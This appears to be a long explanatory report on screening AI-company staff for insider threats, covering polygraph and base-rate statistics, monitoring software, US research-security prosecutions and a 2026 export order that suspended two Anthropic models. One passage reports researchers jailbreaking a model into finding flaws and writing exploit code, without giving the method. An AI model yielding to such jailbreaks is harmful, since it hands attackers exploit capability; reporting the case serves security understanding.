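A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily reactions during questioning, and an examiner uses changes in these reactions to judge whether the person is lying. US law has barred most private employers from using lie detectors on staff since 1988, so the test is not a practical option for most AI companies. It is still useful to study because scientists have tested it far more thoroughly than other checks for spies. The main assessment is the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), which focused on employee screening.

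The review committee measured accuracy on an index where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The index equals the chance that a randomly chosen liar looks more deceptive on the test than a randomly chosen truthful person. The median was 0.86 in 52 sets of laboratory results, covering 3,099 examinations, and 0.89 in seven sets from real investigations. At a threshold that wrongly flagged about 10% of truthful people, the test caught between 43% and 100% of liars, depending on the study.

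These scores probably overstate how well the polygraph would find a spy. Most of the studies used a mock crime, with volunteers who knew exactly what they were lying about and faced no serious consequences. Employers who screen staff must instead ask general questions, such as whether a person has ever revealed secret information, and an honest employee may be unsure of the answer. In investigations of real crimes, examiners often knew some of the evidence beforehand, which could have influenced their judgement. The National Research Council also compared polygraphs with medical tests, which seldom perform as well in ordinary use as in early trials.

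To show what screening would involve, the committee imagined 10,000 employees, including 10 spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, higher than it expected the polygraph to achieve in practice, and calculated the results at two settings.

| Result | Set to catch most spies | Set to limit false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
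| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Share of those failing who are spies | 0.5% | 4.9% |

At the sensitive setting, investigators would have to find eight spies among the 1,606 people who failed. A single accuracy percentage can make a poor screening test look excellent. At the strict setting, for example, the test would classify more than 99.5% of employees correctly but still pass eight of the ten spies.

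The errors might also be more common for some groups than for others. The National Research Council cites evidence that truthful people may react as liars do if they belong to a stigmatised group or know that others suspect them. Foreign researchers in a company worried about foreign spies could be in that position. Trained spies, meanwhile, might be able to appear truthful. Cuban intelligence gave practice polygraphs to Ana Montes, who then spied for it inside the US Defense Intelligence Agency for years. The Council considered such countermeasures a serious concern, though it had no good evidence on how well they work in practice.

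The committee concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees. It also found that the test had some value in deterring violations and prompting people to admit them.

### A check on 1,000 people with access

The same arithmetic applies to any check an AI company might use. If one of 1,000 people with access is hostile, a check that catches 80% of hostile people and wrongly flags 5% of innocent ones would flag, on average, 0.8 hostile people and about 50 innocent ones (5% of 999). Fewer than 2% of the people flagged would be hostile.

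Catching more hostile insiders hardly changes the percentage of flagged people who are hostile. A check that caught every hostile insider but wrongly flagged 5% of the others would raise it only to about 2%. Reducing false alarms has a much larger effect. If the check caught 80% of hostile insiders and wrongly flagged only 1 in 1,000 of the others, about 44% of those flagged would be hostile. Few checks on human behaviour are likely to be that precise.

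If the company cuts the list to 50 people and the share of hostile insiders stays the same, the expected numbers change as follows.

| Expected number | 1,000 people with access | 50 people with access |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile insiders | 1 | 0.05 |
| Hostile insiders the check misses | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Innocent people flagged | About 50 | About 2.5 |
| Share of those flagged who are hostile | 1.6% | 1.6% |

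The shorter list reduces both false accusations and the expected number of thieves 20-fold. The percentage of flagged researchers who are hostile stays the same, because the hostile and innocent groups shrink by the same factor. A manager should therefore be just as doubtful that a flagged researcher is hostile in the smaller company as in the larger one. But the manager would have two or three people to investigate instead of 51, and could treat each of them carefully.

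Shortening the list might change the share of hostile insiders. Keeping only the longest-serving and best-known staff might lower it, but an outside organisation with 50 possible targets instead of 1,000 could put 20 times as much effort into each, which might raise it.

Knowing about a second affiliation would not make a flag much more reliable either. If 2 in 1,000 dual-affiliated researchers were hostile, twice the rate among other researchers, about 3% of those the check flagged would be hostile.

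### Monitoring software and simulated insiders

Companies also use software to look for insiders. Some programs learn each account's normal activity and report departures from it. Others look for sensitive files leaving the network. To test such programs properly, researchers would need records of real insiders among thousands of ordinary colleagues, which companies are reluctant to share.

CERT therefore created artificial data that many researchers use instead. The data simulate logins, emails, web visits and file transfers at an imaginary company with a few malicious employees. In one scenario, a person who has never worked late starts logging in after hours and copying files to a removable drive. Detection programs often score above 90% on these data, but they would probably do worse in a real company, for several reasons.

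The simulations can contain far more malicious employees than a company would expect. One popular version has 70 among 1,000 people. A program that caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the others would flag 56 malicious employees and about 47 innocent ones, so more than half of its flags would be correct. Another version has five malicious employees among 4,000 people. The same program would flag four of them and about 200 innocent people, so only 2% of its flags would be correct. In that version, a program that never flagged anyone would be right about 99.9% of employees.

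Simulated insiders also follow scripts, while a real insider can learn what the software looks for and avoid it. Researchers usually train and test the software on parts of the same simulation, so it may learn quirks of the simulator that don't occur in any real company. Gardner and colleagues, who work at the university that produced the data, say concerns about validity typically limit what synthetic data can contribute. They prefer records of real incidents, despite the gaps in them.

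A program that treats late hours and large transfers as suspicious would also flag ordinary work at an AI company, where researchers start long experiments at night and move huge files. Researchers with two employers may log in from two sites, keep irregular hours and be away for a teaching term. They would probably trigger more than their share of false alarms even if they were no more likely than their colleagues to steal.

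The number of false alarms also grows with the number of checks. A program that reviews 1,000 employees every day and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 would produce about one false alarm a day, or 250 in a working year. Security staff who investigate that many innocent people may start to dismiss the alarms. A company could run a more informative test by having trusted employees imitate a theft on its real network without warning the security team, and counting the false alarms over the same months.

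### Background investigations and continuous vetting

Nobody appears to have published a table like the polygraph one for background investigations or continuous vetting. Of the 209 spies in the PERSEREC database, 138 (about two-thirds) held a security clearance when they began, so they had already passed an official check. This shows that vetting can fail, but the database can't be used to calculate how often, because it cannot include people who would have spied if the government had not turned them away.

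Measuring the failure rate would be difficult. Researchers would have to follow a very large group, since if 1 in 1,000 people were hostile insiders, even a group of 10,000 would include only about ten. They would also need to know what rejected applicants would have done with access. An employer that removes someone after a warning sign cannot find out whether it prevented a theft or lost a loyal employee.

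Martin, who once headed the British government's centre for protecting national infrastructure, writes with Mercer that practitioners still struggle to find valid and reliable signs that a person is becoming an insider threat, and that many established methods have little evidence behind them. They also report that narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others) are associated with a slightly higher risk of harmful behaviour. Because the underlying risk is tiny, almost everyone with those traits is still innocent.

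Continuous vetting has a better rationale than a single check at hiring, because most known insiders turned after they were hired. It can pick up a new debt, arrest or outside company. But this rationale is not evidence that continuous vetting works, and many loyal people also go into debt, get arrested or start companies. A new company registration is probably a more useful sign than a new debt, since an employer can ask about it directly and check the answer.

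### Measures before and during trust

Martin and Mercer divide personnel security into three kinds of measure. Their article is mainly about AI systems that might act as insiders, but the division comes from work on human employees.

Pre-trust measures apply before a person receives access. An employer checks the applicant's identity, criminal record, education and past jobs, and may look for financial pressure or links to hostile groups. These checks can find a false CV or an existing foreign post, but they could not have found Ding's role at Rongshu because it did not yet exist.

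In-trust measures apply once the person has access. They include monitoring software, confidential ways for colleagues to report concerns, and aftercare, meaning continued contact and support for staff in sensitive jobs. Employees tend to accumulate access as they change roles, so an employer can also remove permissions they no longer need. A new grant or a change of duties at the university would be a natural time to review a dual-affiliated researcher's disclosure and access.

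Foundations such as governance and workplace culture support all the other measures. Someone must have the authority to act on a report, and employees must believe that reporting a problem will not ruin an innocent colleague. Gardner and colleagues report that insider misbehaviour is less common where staff feel that their organisation supports them. This does not prove that support prevents misbehaviour, because resentful people may misbehave more and also judge their employer more harshly. But it does give companies a reason to be careful with intrusive checks, which could damage the trust that companies depend on.

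The scheme helps a company notice gaps, such as thorough checks at hiring followed by years of inattention. It does not show how much each measure reduces the risk. Martin and Mercer stress that insiders adapt and that no single measure is a complete solution.

### Deterrence and follow-up checks

Supporters of screening reply that much of its value lies in deterrence, which a count of correct flags does not measure. A person who expects a careful check may never apply for the job, and an employee who expects monitoring may decide against a theft. Martin and Mercer recommend that organisations make would-be insiders feel vulnerable to detection. The National Research Council accepted that even the polygraph probably deters some violations, although it found only indirect evidence for this.

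Deterrence depends on what people believe about a check, which may differ from how well it works. An employee tempted by money might overestimate the company's monitoring and leave the files alone. A foreign intelligence service is more likely to know the weaknesses and prepare its agent for them. Screening may also deter honest researchers, as the biosecurity board feared. The National Research Council also warned that managers who trust a weak test too much may relax controls that work better.

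Supporters also point out that a check need not decide what happens to an employee. The National Research Council advised agencies that kept the polygraph to treat a failed test only as a reason for a detailed investigation, never as grounds for action against an employee. Doctors use imperfect tests similarly when they can follow them with a more accurate one. No follow-up test of that kind exists for spying, but a company can at least combine different kinds of evidence.

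In the example of 1,000 people, a second check with the same error rates would leave about three of the 51 flagged people under suspicion, each with a roughly 20% chance of being hostile. However, the chance of missing the hostile insider would rise from 20% to 36%. The improvement also depends on the two checks making unrelated mistakes. If the first flags a researcher for contacts abroad and the second is an interviewer who finds the same contacts suspicious, the company has counted one fact twice. A review of which files the researcher copied would be a much better second check.

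## Measured effects of policing researchers' affiliations

A government or employer can police researchers' outside affiliations directly, rather than use background checks to pick out a hostile person among many honest ones. The United States began policing affiliations on a large scale in 2018, when it started investigating hundreds of scientists suspected of hiding foreign posts and grants. Economists have since measured some of the effects. Restricting second affiliations also means losing their contribution to research, and there is an estimate of this loss for AI.

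### What a company post adds to a professor's papers

In *I, Google*, Yue (2023) studied 3,965 AI researchers who had listed both a university and a company on the same paper. At leading AI conferences, papers with company involvement averaged 115 citations within five years, compared with 38 for other papers. Much of that gap exists because companies hire people whose work is already widely cited.

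To remove this effect, Yue compared papers that the same person wrote in the same year. Joelle Pineau, for example, worked for both McGill University and Facebook in 2018, so Yue compared the papers she published with company colleagues to those she published with university colleagues only. Yue also adjusted for the university and the co-authors' experience, and measured citations against the average for the same field and year. Company involvement was associated with 12% to 44% more citations, depending on the statistical model.

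The 44% figure compares a paper written entirely under company affiliations with one written entirely under university ones. Only 5% of the papers in the sample were entirely corporate. In the same model, a paper with an even mix of the two would have about 20% more citations than a purely academic one. The citation advantage was greater among highly cited papers and at companies that published more research, which fits Yue's explanation that companies supply data, computing power and engineers that universities lack.

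Working with a company also shifted research towards the company's interests. The same researchers wrote more about computer science, engineering and language processing and less about medicine, biochemistry and physics when company colleagues were involved. A university or public funder could reasonably see this shift as a loss even if the papers attract more citations.

Yue describes the citation result as a conditional correlation, not a measured effect of the company post. Researchers may take their most promising ideas to the company, and companies may block some papers from publication. The citation data cover only papers published before 2018, when laboratories such as Facebook's published freely. A developer that keeps its best work secret would add less to public science. The result gives no evidence that researchers needed their own copy of a model.

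If a ban on dual posts forced professors to choose one employer, many might choose the company, and public research could lose more than it does now. According to a Becker Friedman Institute summary of the payroll study by Akcigit and colleagues, AI researchers who moved permanently into industry published 65% fewer papers a year afterwards. They also earned 63% more than similar people who changed jobs within academia.

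### The China Initiative and the NIH investigations

The American campaign against hidden foreign ties had two main parts. In August 2018 Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, asked universities to investigate foreign influence and undisclosed foreign funding. That November the Justice Department launched the China Initiative to investigate and prosecute Chinese economic espionage. On 23 February 2022 the department replaced the initiative with a broader strategy against threats from foreign states, according to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*.

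*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that the Justice Department's China Initiative openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and criminally charged two dozen. A list by the advocacy group APA Justice, *Watch Out for Unexplained Changes in the DOJ Online Report*, names 24 academic and government scientists, nine of whom were acquitted or had their charges dismissed. In November 2020, a government report called academia "one of our most vulnerable sectors". According to the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology, the same report conceded that the Justice Department had won convictions in only three cases involving academics, none for economic espionage.

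Valdez, Runko and colleagues (2026), in *Brief Summary of NIH Foreign Interference Cases*, report that the NIH has received allegations about 721 scientists since 2017. By 12 June 2026 it had contacted the employers of 273 of them.

| Result among the 273 scientists | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed affiliation | 238 | 87% |
| Undisclosed grant support | 197 | 72% |
| Undisclosed award from a talent programme | 140 | 51% |
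| At least one serious violation | 236 | 86% |
| No violation found | 10 | 4% |
| Resigned or lost their job | 122 | 45% |
| Removed from NIH grants | 179 | 66% |
| Criminal conviction | 3 | 1% |

A "serious violation" here means a hidden grant, talent award, patent, shareholding or other financial interest, and does not imply theft. The 86% also does not measure how common concealment is among scientists with foreign ties, because the NIH pursued fewer than half of the allegations, presumably the stronger ones, and judged the results itself.

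Funders have good reasons to care about hidden support even when nobody steals anything. Allison Lerner, the inspector general of the National Science Foundation, told Congress that disclosure helps the agency assess competing obligations and distribute money fairly (Thomas, 2022, *US Research Security Campaign Under Strain as Cases Falter*). The government recovered, or reached agreements to recover, a total of $39.6 million in 55 of the NIH cases. An AI company that pays for a researcher's full working time has a similar interest in knowing who else is paying for that time.

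Judging by the NIH figures, researchers also have little reason to expect leniency for coming forward. In cases that began with a self-disclosure, 46 of 85 scientists (54%) resigned or lost their jobs, compared with 35% in cases that NIH staff found themselves. The comparison is not entirely fair, because some of the self-disclosures probably came from employers that had already investigated a scientist. Moffitt Cancer Center alone accounted for a fifth of the self-disclosures. Still, an AI developer that depends on its staff to report second posts would do well to make honest reporting visibly safer than being found out.

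The concern involved China in about 89% of the 273 cases, and most of the scientists identified as Asian. According to *Pandora's Box*, Monica Bertagnolli, a later NIH director, acknowledged in 2024 that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian and Asian American colleagues.

### Charles Lieber and three failed prosecutions

The clearest proven case of a hidden affiliation is that of Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist with large federal grants. He had joined the Thousand Talents Plan, a Chinese recruitment programme, through a contract with Wuhan University of Technology that offered up to $50,000 a month. In December 2021 a jury took less than three hours to convict him of lying about the programme and failing to report income from it. Prosecutors did not accuse him of giving China any secrets. Thomas writes that Lieber came across at trial as cavalier about his work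 in China and about investigators' questions, rather than as someone who set out to exploit American institutions.

In April 2023 a judge sentenced Lieber to the two days he had already spent in jail, six months of home confinement and a fine. In 2025 he took a full-time post at Tsinghua University's graduate school in Shenzhen, so punishing his concealment did not keep his expertise in the United States.

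Federal agents arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021, and prosecutors accused him of leaving Chinese ties off an application to the Department of Energy. They dropped every charge a year later, before trial, reportedly after learning from the department that its form had not required him to list those ties and that listing them would not have changed its decision. His research group had dispersed by then.

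Prosecutors accused Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, of hiding a minor post at a Chinese university to get around a law that stops NASA from funding joint work with China. The jury could not agree on a verdict, and in September 2021 a judge acquitted him. The university had dismissed Hu when he could not renew his permission to work. It later promised to rehire and compensate him.

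Prosecutors accused Feng Tao, a chemical engineer at the University of Kansas, of concealing a position at Fuzhou University in China. In April 2022 a jury convicted him of three counts of wire fraud and one of making a false statement. The trial judge threw out the fraud convictions that September because there was no evidence that he had cheated the funders out of money. In July 2024 an appeals court overturned the remaining conviction 2–1, holding that prosecutors had not shown that his omission on a university form could have affected any federal funding decision.

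The cases against Chen and Tao both failed over whether the missing information mattered to the agency funding the research. A vague question about outside activities can lead an honest researcher to leave something out by mistake and give a dishonest one an excuse for doing so. A developer could avoid both problems by asking about every paid or unpaid role, giving examples, and explaining which roles would change a person's access to its models.

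### The evidence of stolen technology

Some of the China Initiative's guilty verdicts involved clear economic espionage and theft of technology, while others punished what looked like minor administrative breaches, according to an Axios article republished in part by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Many scientists concluded that the Initiative had found almost nothing. In his editorial *The China Initiative must end*, Thorp (2022), the editor of the *Science* journals, found very little evidence, if any, that trade secrets had reached China. That may be fair for university professors, but it is too strong for the Initiative as a whole.

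Yu Zhou and Li Chen, a married couple who each worked for about ten years at the research institute of a children's hospital in Ohio, admitted conspiring to steal trade secrets about isolating exosomes, tiny particles that cells release and that doctors can use to study disease. While still working there, they set up a company in China to sell products based on the hospital's methods. Shannon You, a chemist who had worked for Coca-Cola, copied formulas for the lining of drink cans and planned to use them in a Chinese venture. She had also sought support from the Thousand Talents Plan. A jury convicted her of economic espionage in April 2021.

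In both cases, as in Linwei Ding's, an employee with access to valuable files had a hidden interest in a company that could use them. The cases support the argument in the think-tank report *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (Tromblay, 2025) that insiders are the most damaging route for Chinese economic espionage and that talent programmes encourage such espionage. They do not show how many people with hidden affiliations steal.

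Theft is hard to prove. The Dutch government could establish what A. Q. Khan had been able to see, but not what he had taken, and prosecutors who suspect a transfer may have evidence only of a false disclosure form. This can explain why they bring disclosure charges, but a conviction on those charges is not evidence of theft. Emily Weinstein, an analyst at CSET, argued for separating research-integrity cases from espionage cases because grouping them "does more harm than good". Matthew Olsen, the official who ended the China Initiative, said genuine national security concerns had driven the Justice Department's decisions, though he accepted that the programme had created a perception of bias.

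The NIH cases may also be a poor guide to what would happen at an AI company. None of the three convictions was for theft, even though 140 scientists had hidden a talent award. But academic scientists publish most of their results, so a foreign sponsor can often get them by waiting, which wouldn't work for secret model weights. A hidden contract that did little harm in a university laboratory could do much more if the researcher were able to copy a frontier model.

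### Effects on scientists in the United States

The campaign created a natural experiment, an outside event that changes conditions for some people and leaves a similar group largely alone. In *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) used it to compare two groups of established life scientists at American institutions. The first group was 35,140 scientists who had published with someone at a Chinese institution between 2010 and 2014, and the second was 78,086 who had worked with foreign colleagues but none in China. Jia and colleagues measured how the gap between the groups changed after 2018, a method called difference-in-differences.

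Newer papers have had less time to collect citations, so the raw averages fell in both groups. For papers from 2019 to 2021, yearly citations were 37.3% of their 2015–2018 level among scientists with Chinese partners and 41.7% in the comparison group, a relative loss of about 11% (37.3/41.7 ≈ 0.89). After adjusting for earlier productivity and other differences, Jia and colleagues put the loss at about 10%. The number of papers fell by only about 2%.

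The NIH cases disclosed by July 2021 involved 214 people, at most 0.6% of these scientists, so most of the loss must have occurred among scientists the NIH had never accused. Interviews with 12 scientists suggest how this happened. Several had stopped starting projects with Chinese colleagues, which cut them off from students, laboratories and machines their work relied on. Some believed they had to choose between American grants and Chinese partners, because a mistake in reporting the partnership might bring intense scrutiny.

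The pandemic is the main alternative explanation for the decline. China's strict controls could have disrupted work with Chinese partners more than work with others, and the comparison would not remove that effect. But the decline began in 2019, before the pandemic, and was larger in fields that relied more on NIH money. Both facts make the investigations a more likely cause. Scientists at universities with publicly known investigations did no worse than those elsewhere. This result is harder to interpret because fear may have spread to every campus, or part of the decline may have had another cause.

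Jia and colleagues also could not tell whether the papers had become weaker or other scientists had become less willing to cite them. The NIH investigations and the China Initiative began within three months of each other, so the 10% cannot be divided between them and is best read as the combined effect of American pressure on ties with China, possibly with some contribution from the pandemic.

### Effects on scientists in China

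*Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) examined the Chinese side of US-China research partnerships, comparing 23,662 researchers in China who had relied heavily on American co-authors with 17,858 who had relied on Europeans. Neither group included anyone with co-authors from both regions. After 2018, yearly citations to the group with American co-authors fell by about 6% relative to the other group, and its papers in leading journals fell by about 9%. These researchers found new co-authors at the usual rate, but the average quality of their co-authors, judged by citation records, declined.

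This design accounts for the pandemic better, since both groups worked in China under the same controls. But it is no better at isolating the effect of one policy, because Aghion and colleagues use "China Initiative" to mean all the restrictions that the US government placed on research with China in 2018, including the NIH investigations. Their estimate may also be high, as they note that Li and Wang (2024) found a considerably smaller effect with a similar design.

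Flynn and colleagues (2024) found that Chinese authors began citing American authors less after the Initiative. American scientists with Chinese partners probably had more readers in China than their colleagues did, so some of their 10% loss could reflect this change in citation rather than a decline in their science.

Aghion and colleagues roughly estimate that Chinese researchers published about 60,000 papers in leading journals in 2021 and would have published about 72,000 without the lost American partnerships. They put the loss across all journals at about 4%. They describe the national effect as relatively modest because China's output kept growing quickly. The loss per affected scientist was similar in the United States, though an official who wanted to slow a rival might still regard China's missing papers as a success.

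Chinese researchers also turned to other partners. *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, from the Australian think tank ASPI, reports that US-Chinese collaboration in critical technologies peaked in 2019, though the United States remained China's largest research partner. Aghion's team and Jia's roughly estimated the campaign's harm, but neither tried to count the thefts it prevented.

### Fear among scientists of Chinese origin

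Between December 2021 and March 2022, Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid to conduct research and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more. Yet 89% wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

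Of the 445 researchers who intended to avoid federal grants, 84% cited fear of legal liability for mistakes in forms and disclosures, and 66% cited worry that their work with Chinese colleagues would bring suspicion on them. Many were therefore willing to forgo research money to avoid the disclosure process. At an AI company, the equivalent would be a talented candidate who never applies, or an employee who gives up a harmless university post to avoid explaining it.

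The percentages are probably too high for the whole population. Xie and colleagues could not draw a random sample because no national list of these scientists exists. People with strong feelings may have been more likely to respond, and some may have exaggerated. The survey was conducted for the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group founded in response to Gang Chen's arrest, and prosecutors dropped the charges against Chen while the survey was under way.

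The survey also had no comparison group and no earlier round, so it cannot show how much fear the government's policy caused. Respondents who felt unsafe blamed anti-Asian hatred and violence (65%) almost as often as government investigations (67%). The answers are better evidence of why people felt afraid than of how many changed their plans.

Publication records allow a partial check of the policy's effect. Xie and colleagues traced scientists' addresses across more than 2.3 million papers and found that moves back to China accelerated after 2018 in most fields. But by 2018 the number of junior scientists returning each year had already reached four to five times its 2005–2010 level, helped by rising Chinese research spending. By 2021 it was five to six times the 2005–2010 level outside the life sciences. The policy may have added to a flow that had already begun, and those who left were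 a very small share of Chinese-origin scientists in the United States.

In a 2021 survey cited by Aghion and colleagues, 16% of scientists at leading American universities who had recently done research involving China had unexpectedly ended or suspended a collaboration, most often to distance themselves from Chinese partners because of the China Initiative. Thomas reports that nearly 20% of respondents to an American Physical Society survey had withdrawn from international collaborations because of research security policies. Some had stopped writing recommendation letters for graduating students applying for jobs in China.

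### Disclosure rules after the investigations

Researchers and universities had complained for years that they did not know what they had to report. In January 2021 the first Trump administration issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), which requires federal agencies to set consistent disclosure rules for the researchers they fund. These researchers must report their jobs and appointments, other sources of research support and any part in a foreign talent programme. The memorandum also requires institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal science funding to run a research security programme. The White House issued guidelines in January 2022, but they did not specify what agencies should do with the information.

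The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 barred people in "malign" foreign talent recruitment programmes from working on federally funded research. A programme counts as malign only if it meets two conditions. First, it must offer pay or other benefits in return for something harmful, such as transferring intellectual property without permission, recruiting others, hiding the arrangement or accepting a contract the researcher cannot end. Second, its sponsor must be a country of concern (China, Russia, Iran or North Korea), an organisation based in one, or a listed institution or programme. Ordinary conference talks, publications and open exchanges remain allowed.

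This definition is a useful model for AI developers because it focuses on the terms of a contract. A contract that requires a researcher to keep secrets from their main employer creates a conflict wherever the sponsor is based, so a company could drop the list of countries and keep the questions about terms.

The federal rules do little to protect model weights because they apply only to people who receive federal research money. A professor with a government grant has to report a part-time post at an AI company on a disclosure form, but the funding agency does not pass the form to the company. An engineer with a secret contract abroad and no federal grant does not have to fill in the form. The developer therefore has to ask researchers about their affiliations and check the answers itself.

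### The White House budget office's 2026 proposal

On 29 May 2026 the White House Office of Management and Budget proposed a much broader rule. According to *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research* (Zhang, 2026), it would bar researchers from spending federal awards on any collaboration with foreign adversaries, "countries of particular concern" or countries under certain national security restrictions. Exceptions would have to be authorised by law or by a political appointee. The rule would also stop most awards from going directly to foreign organisations, though they could still take part as subcontractors.

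The office compared its proposal to the Wolf Amendment, the law at issue in Anming Hu's case. That law covers only a few agencies and bilateral work with China. The proposed rule would cover grants from across the government and multinational projects, so one Chinese member could force American grant holders out of a large consortium. Cole Donovan, a former White House science official now at the campaign group Stand Up for Science, warned that the wording might reach some European allies because the United States had restricted chip exports to them. Donovan also expected universities to cut back on foreign work rather than ask for exceptions.

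*How Trump’s “America First” Administration Could Shut U.S. Scientists Out* (Song, 2026) reports that the proposal drew nearly 500,000 public comments. The office had wanted the rule to take effect by 1 October, but it was still a proposal on 7 December, when *Proposed OMB rule would upend scientific research, experts say* (McLean, 2026) described experts' objections.

NSPM-33 and the talent-programme ban mainly target hidden ties and harmful contract terms, but the proposed rule would also restrict disclosed collaborations. Scientists would lose federal support for the same joint projects whether they had reported their foreign partners or concealed them, so they would have less reason to report new ones.

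## Access rules based on nationality

The United States also restricts access to technology by nationality, which is different from dual affiliation. Charles Lieber, the Harvard chemist who hid a contract with a Chinese university, is an American citizen, while a Canadian engineer at a frontier developer may have no other employer. In June 2026, a nationality rule led Anthropic to shut down two of its models worldwide for more than two weeks.

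### Deemed exports

Suppose a frontier developer in San Francisco employs a Chinese engineer on a temporary work visa. She tests an unreleased model for knowledge that could help someone build a chemical weapon. Letting her see controlled technology would be a deemed export to China, even though neither she nor the technology leaves California, and the developer may need a licence first.

This can happen even if the model itself is not on any control list. In a Just Security article on how AI companies could vet foreign staff, Khawam and Schnabel argue that a model's answers can sometimes count as controlled technology. If the model told the engineer how to make controlled equipment, the developer might have exported that information by letting her run the test.

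Under the export rules, "US persons" can see controlled technology without a licence. According to the Justice Department, the term covers citizens, permanent residents (green card holders), refugees and people with asylum. Access therefore depends on immigration status as well as nationality, so two Chinese citizens in the same lab can have different access rights if only one has a green card.

Each licence application covers one person and includes a CV, which officials use to assess the risk that the person will pass the technology on. The company must keep the employee away from the controlled work while it waits for a decision. Exceptions let companies share some technology with nationals of partner countries without a licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. Separate rules cover military technology, and under them the government's policy is to refuse licences for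 Chinese nationals. A developer can't always predict which rules a model's answer will fall under, so Khawam and Schnabel expect some companies to keep certain employees out of weapons-related tests entirely.

The law on model weights is less settled. A January 2025 rule put export controls on the weights of some advanced models, but the Trump administration decided not to enforce it, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown.

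### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring a licence before any foreign person, from any country and in any location, could use either model. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter expressly included deemed exports and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order therefore covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to DW, it could also have stopped its staff in allied countries such as Canada and the United Kingdom from using the models.

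Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, and its foreign staff lost access too. Some accounts say the order covers all "foreign nationals", but Mayer Brown uses the legal term "foreign person", which excludes green-card holders.

The letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The letter gave no details. Anthropic understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had used one to make Fable 5 find flaws in software and, in one case, write code that exploited a flaw. An unnamed source told the news site Semafor that the reason was also partly a suspicion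 that a group linked to China had already gained access to Mythos 5, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026).

Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. It argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop new releases across the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted it to do so through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Anthropic had a large commercial interest in getting the models back online, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position.

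Lutnick first relaxed the order on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he let Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 without a licence, along with a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored both models the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter that, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often.

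Insider risk seems to have had little to do with the outcome. The fix changed what Fable 5 would answer, and none of the commitments Anthropic announced to the government concerned staff vetting. Anthropic's foreign employees also regained Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, before the public regained Fable 5. Officials who saw those employees as the main danger would hardly have restored their access first. Insurance Journal connects the order with growing worry in Washington about stolen weights and insider threats, but only as something happening at the same time.

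### Remote access as an export

The letter's legal basis was new. The Commerce Department had said in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no source code or underlying technology. Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests some lawmakers thought the department did not yet have that power. Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement that covered every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

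If the department's new reading stands, answering a question over the internet would be an export, and sending a prompt would need the same licence as copying the weights. Developers would then have less reason to offer foreign researchers the safer kinds of access, in which the model stays on the developer's servers. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's powers.

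Four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask whether his department had followed the consultation process that the law requires for new controls on emerging technology. They also asked what evidence he had and whether he had judged other companies' models by the same standard (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. He said companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread (S&P Global, 2026). A developer could therefore receive a similar order about its next model and have to cut off its foreign staff the same day.

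### Technology control plans and substantive contacts

Khawam and Schnabel want AI companies to prepare by writing technology control plans, as defence contractors, chip makers and universities have done for decades. The Commerce Department expects such a plan to cover management commitment, physical and information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation. A company can log who opens a folder of blueprints, but an AI model can produce controlled information that was never in any folder, so an AI company would have to log what employees ask the model and what it answers.

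Under their proposal, the amount of vetting would depend on what a person can access. Most employees would need only an immigration status check and a search of government lists of restricted people. Those who query unreleased models, or run tests involving weapons or cyberattacks, would go through a deeper review of their foreign ties. The most rigorous checks would apply to the few who can move the weights or switch off a model's safeguards. The SL5 standard's personnel tiers work in a similar way.

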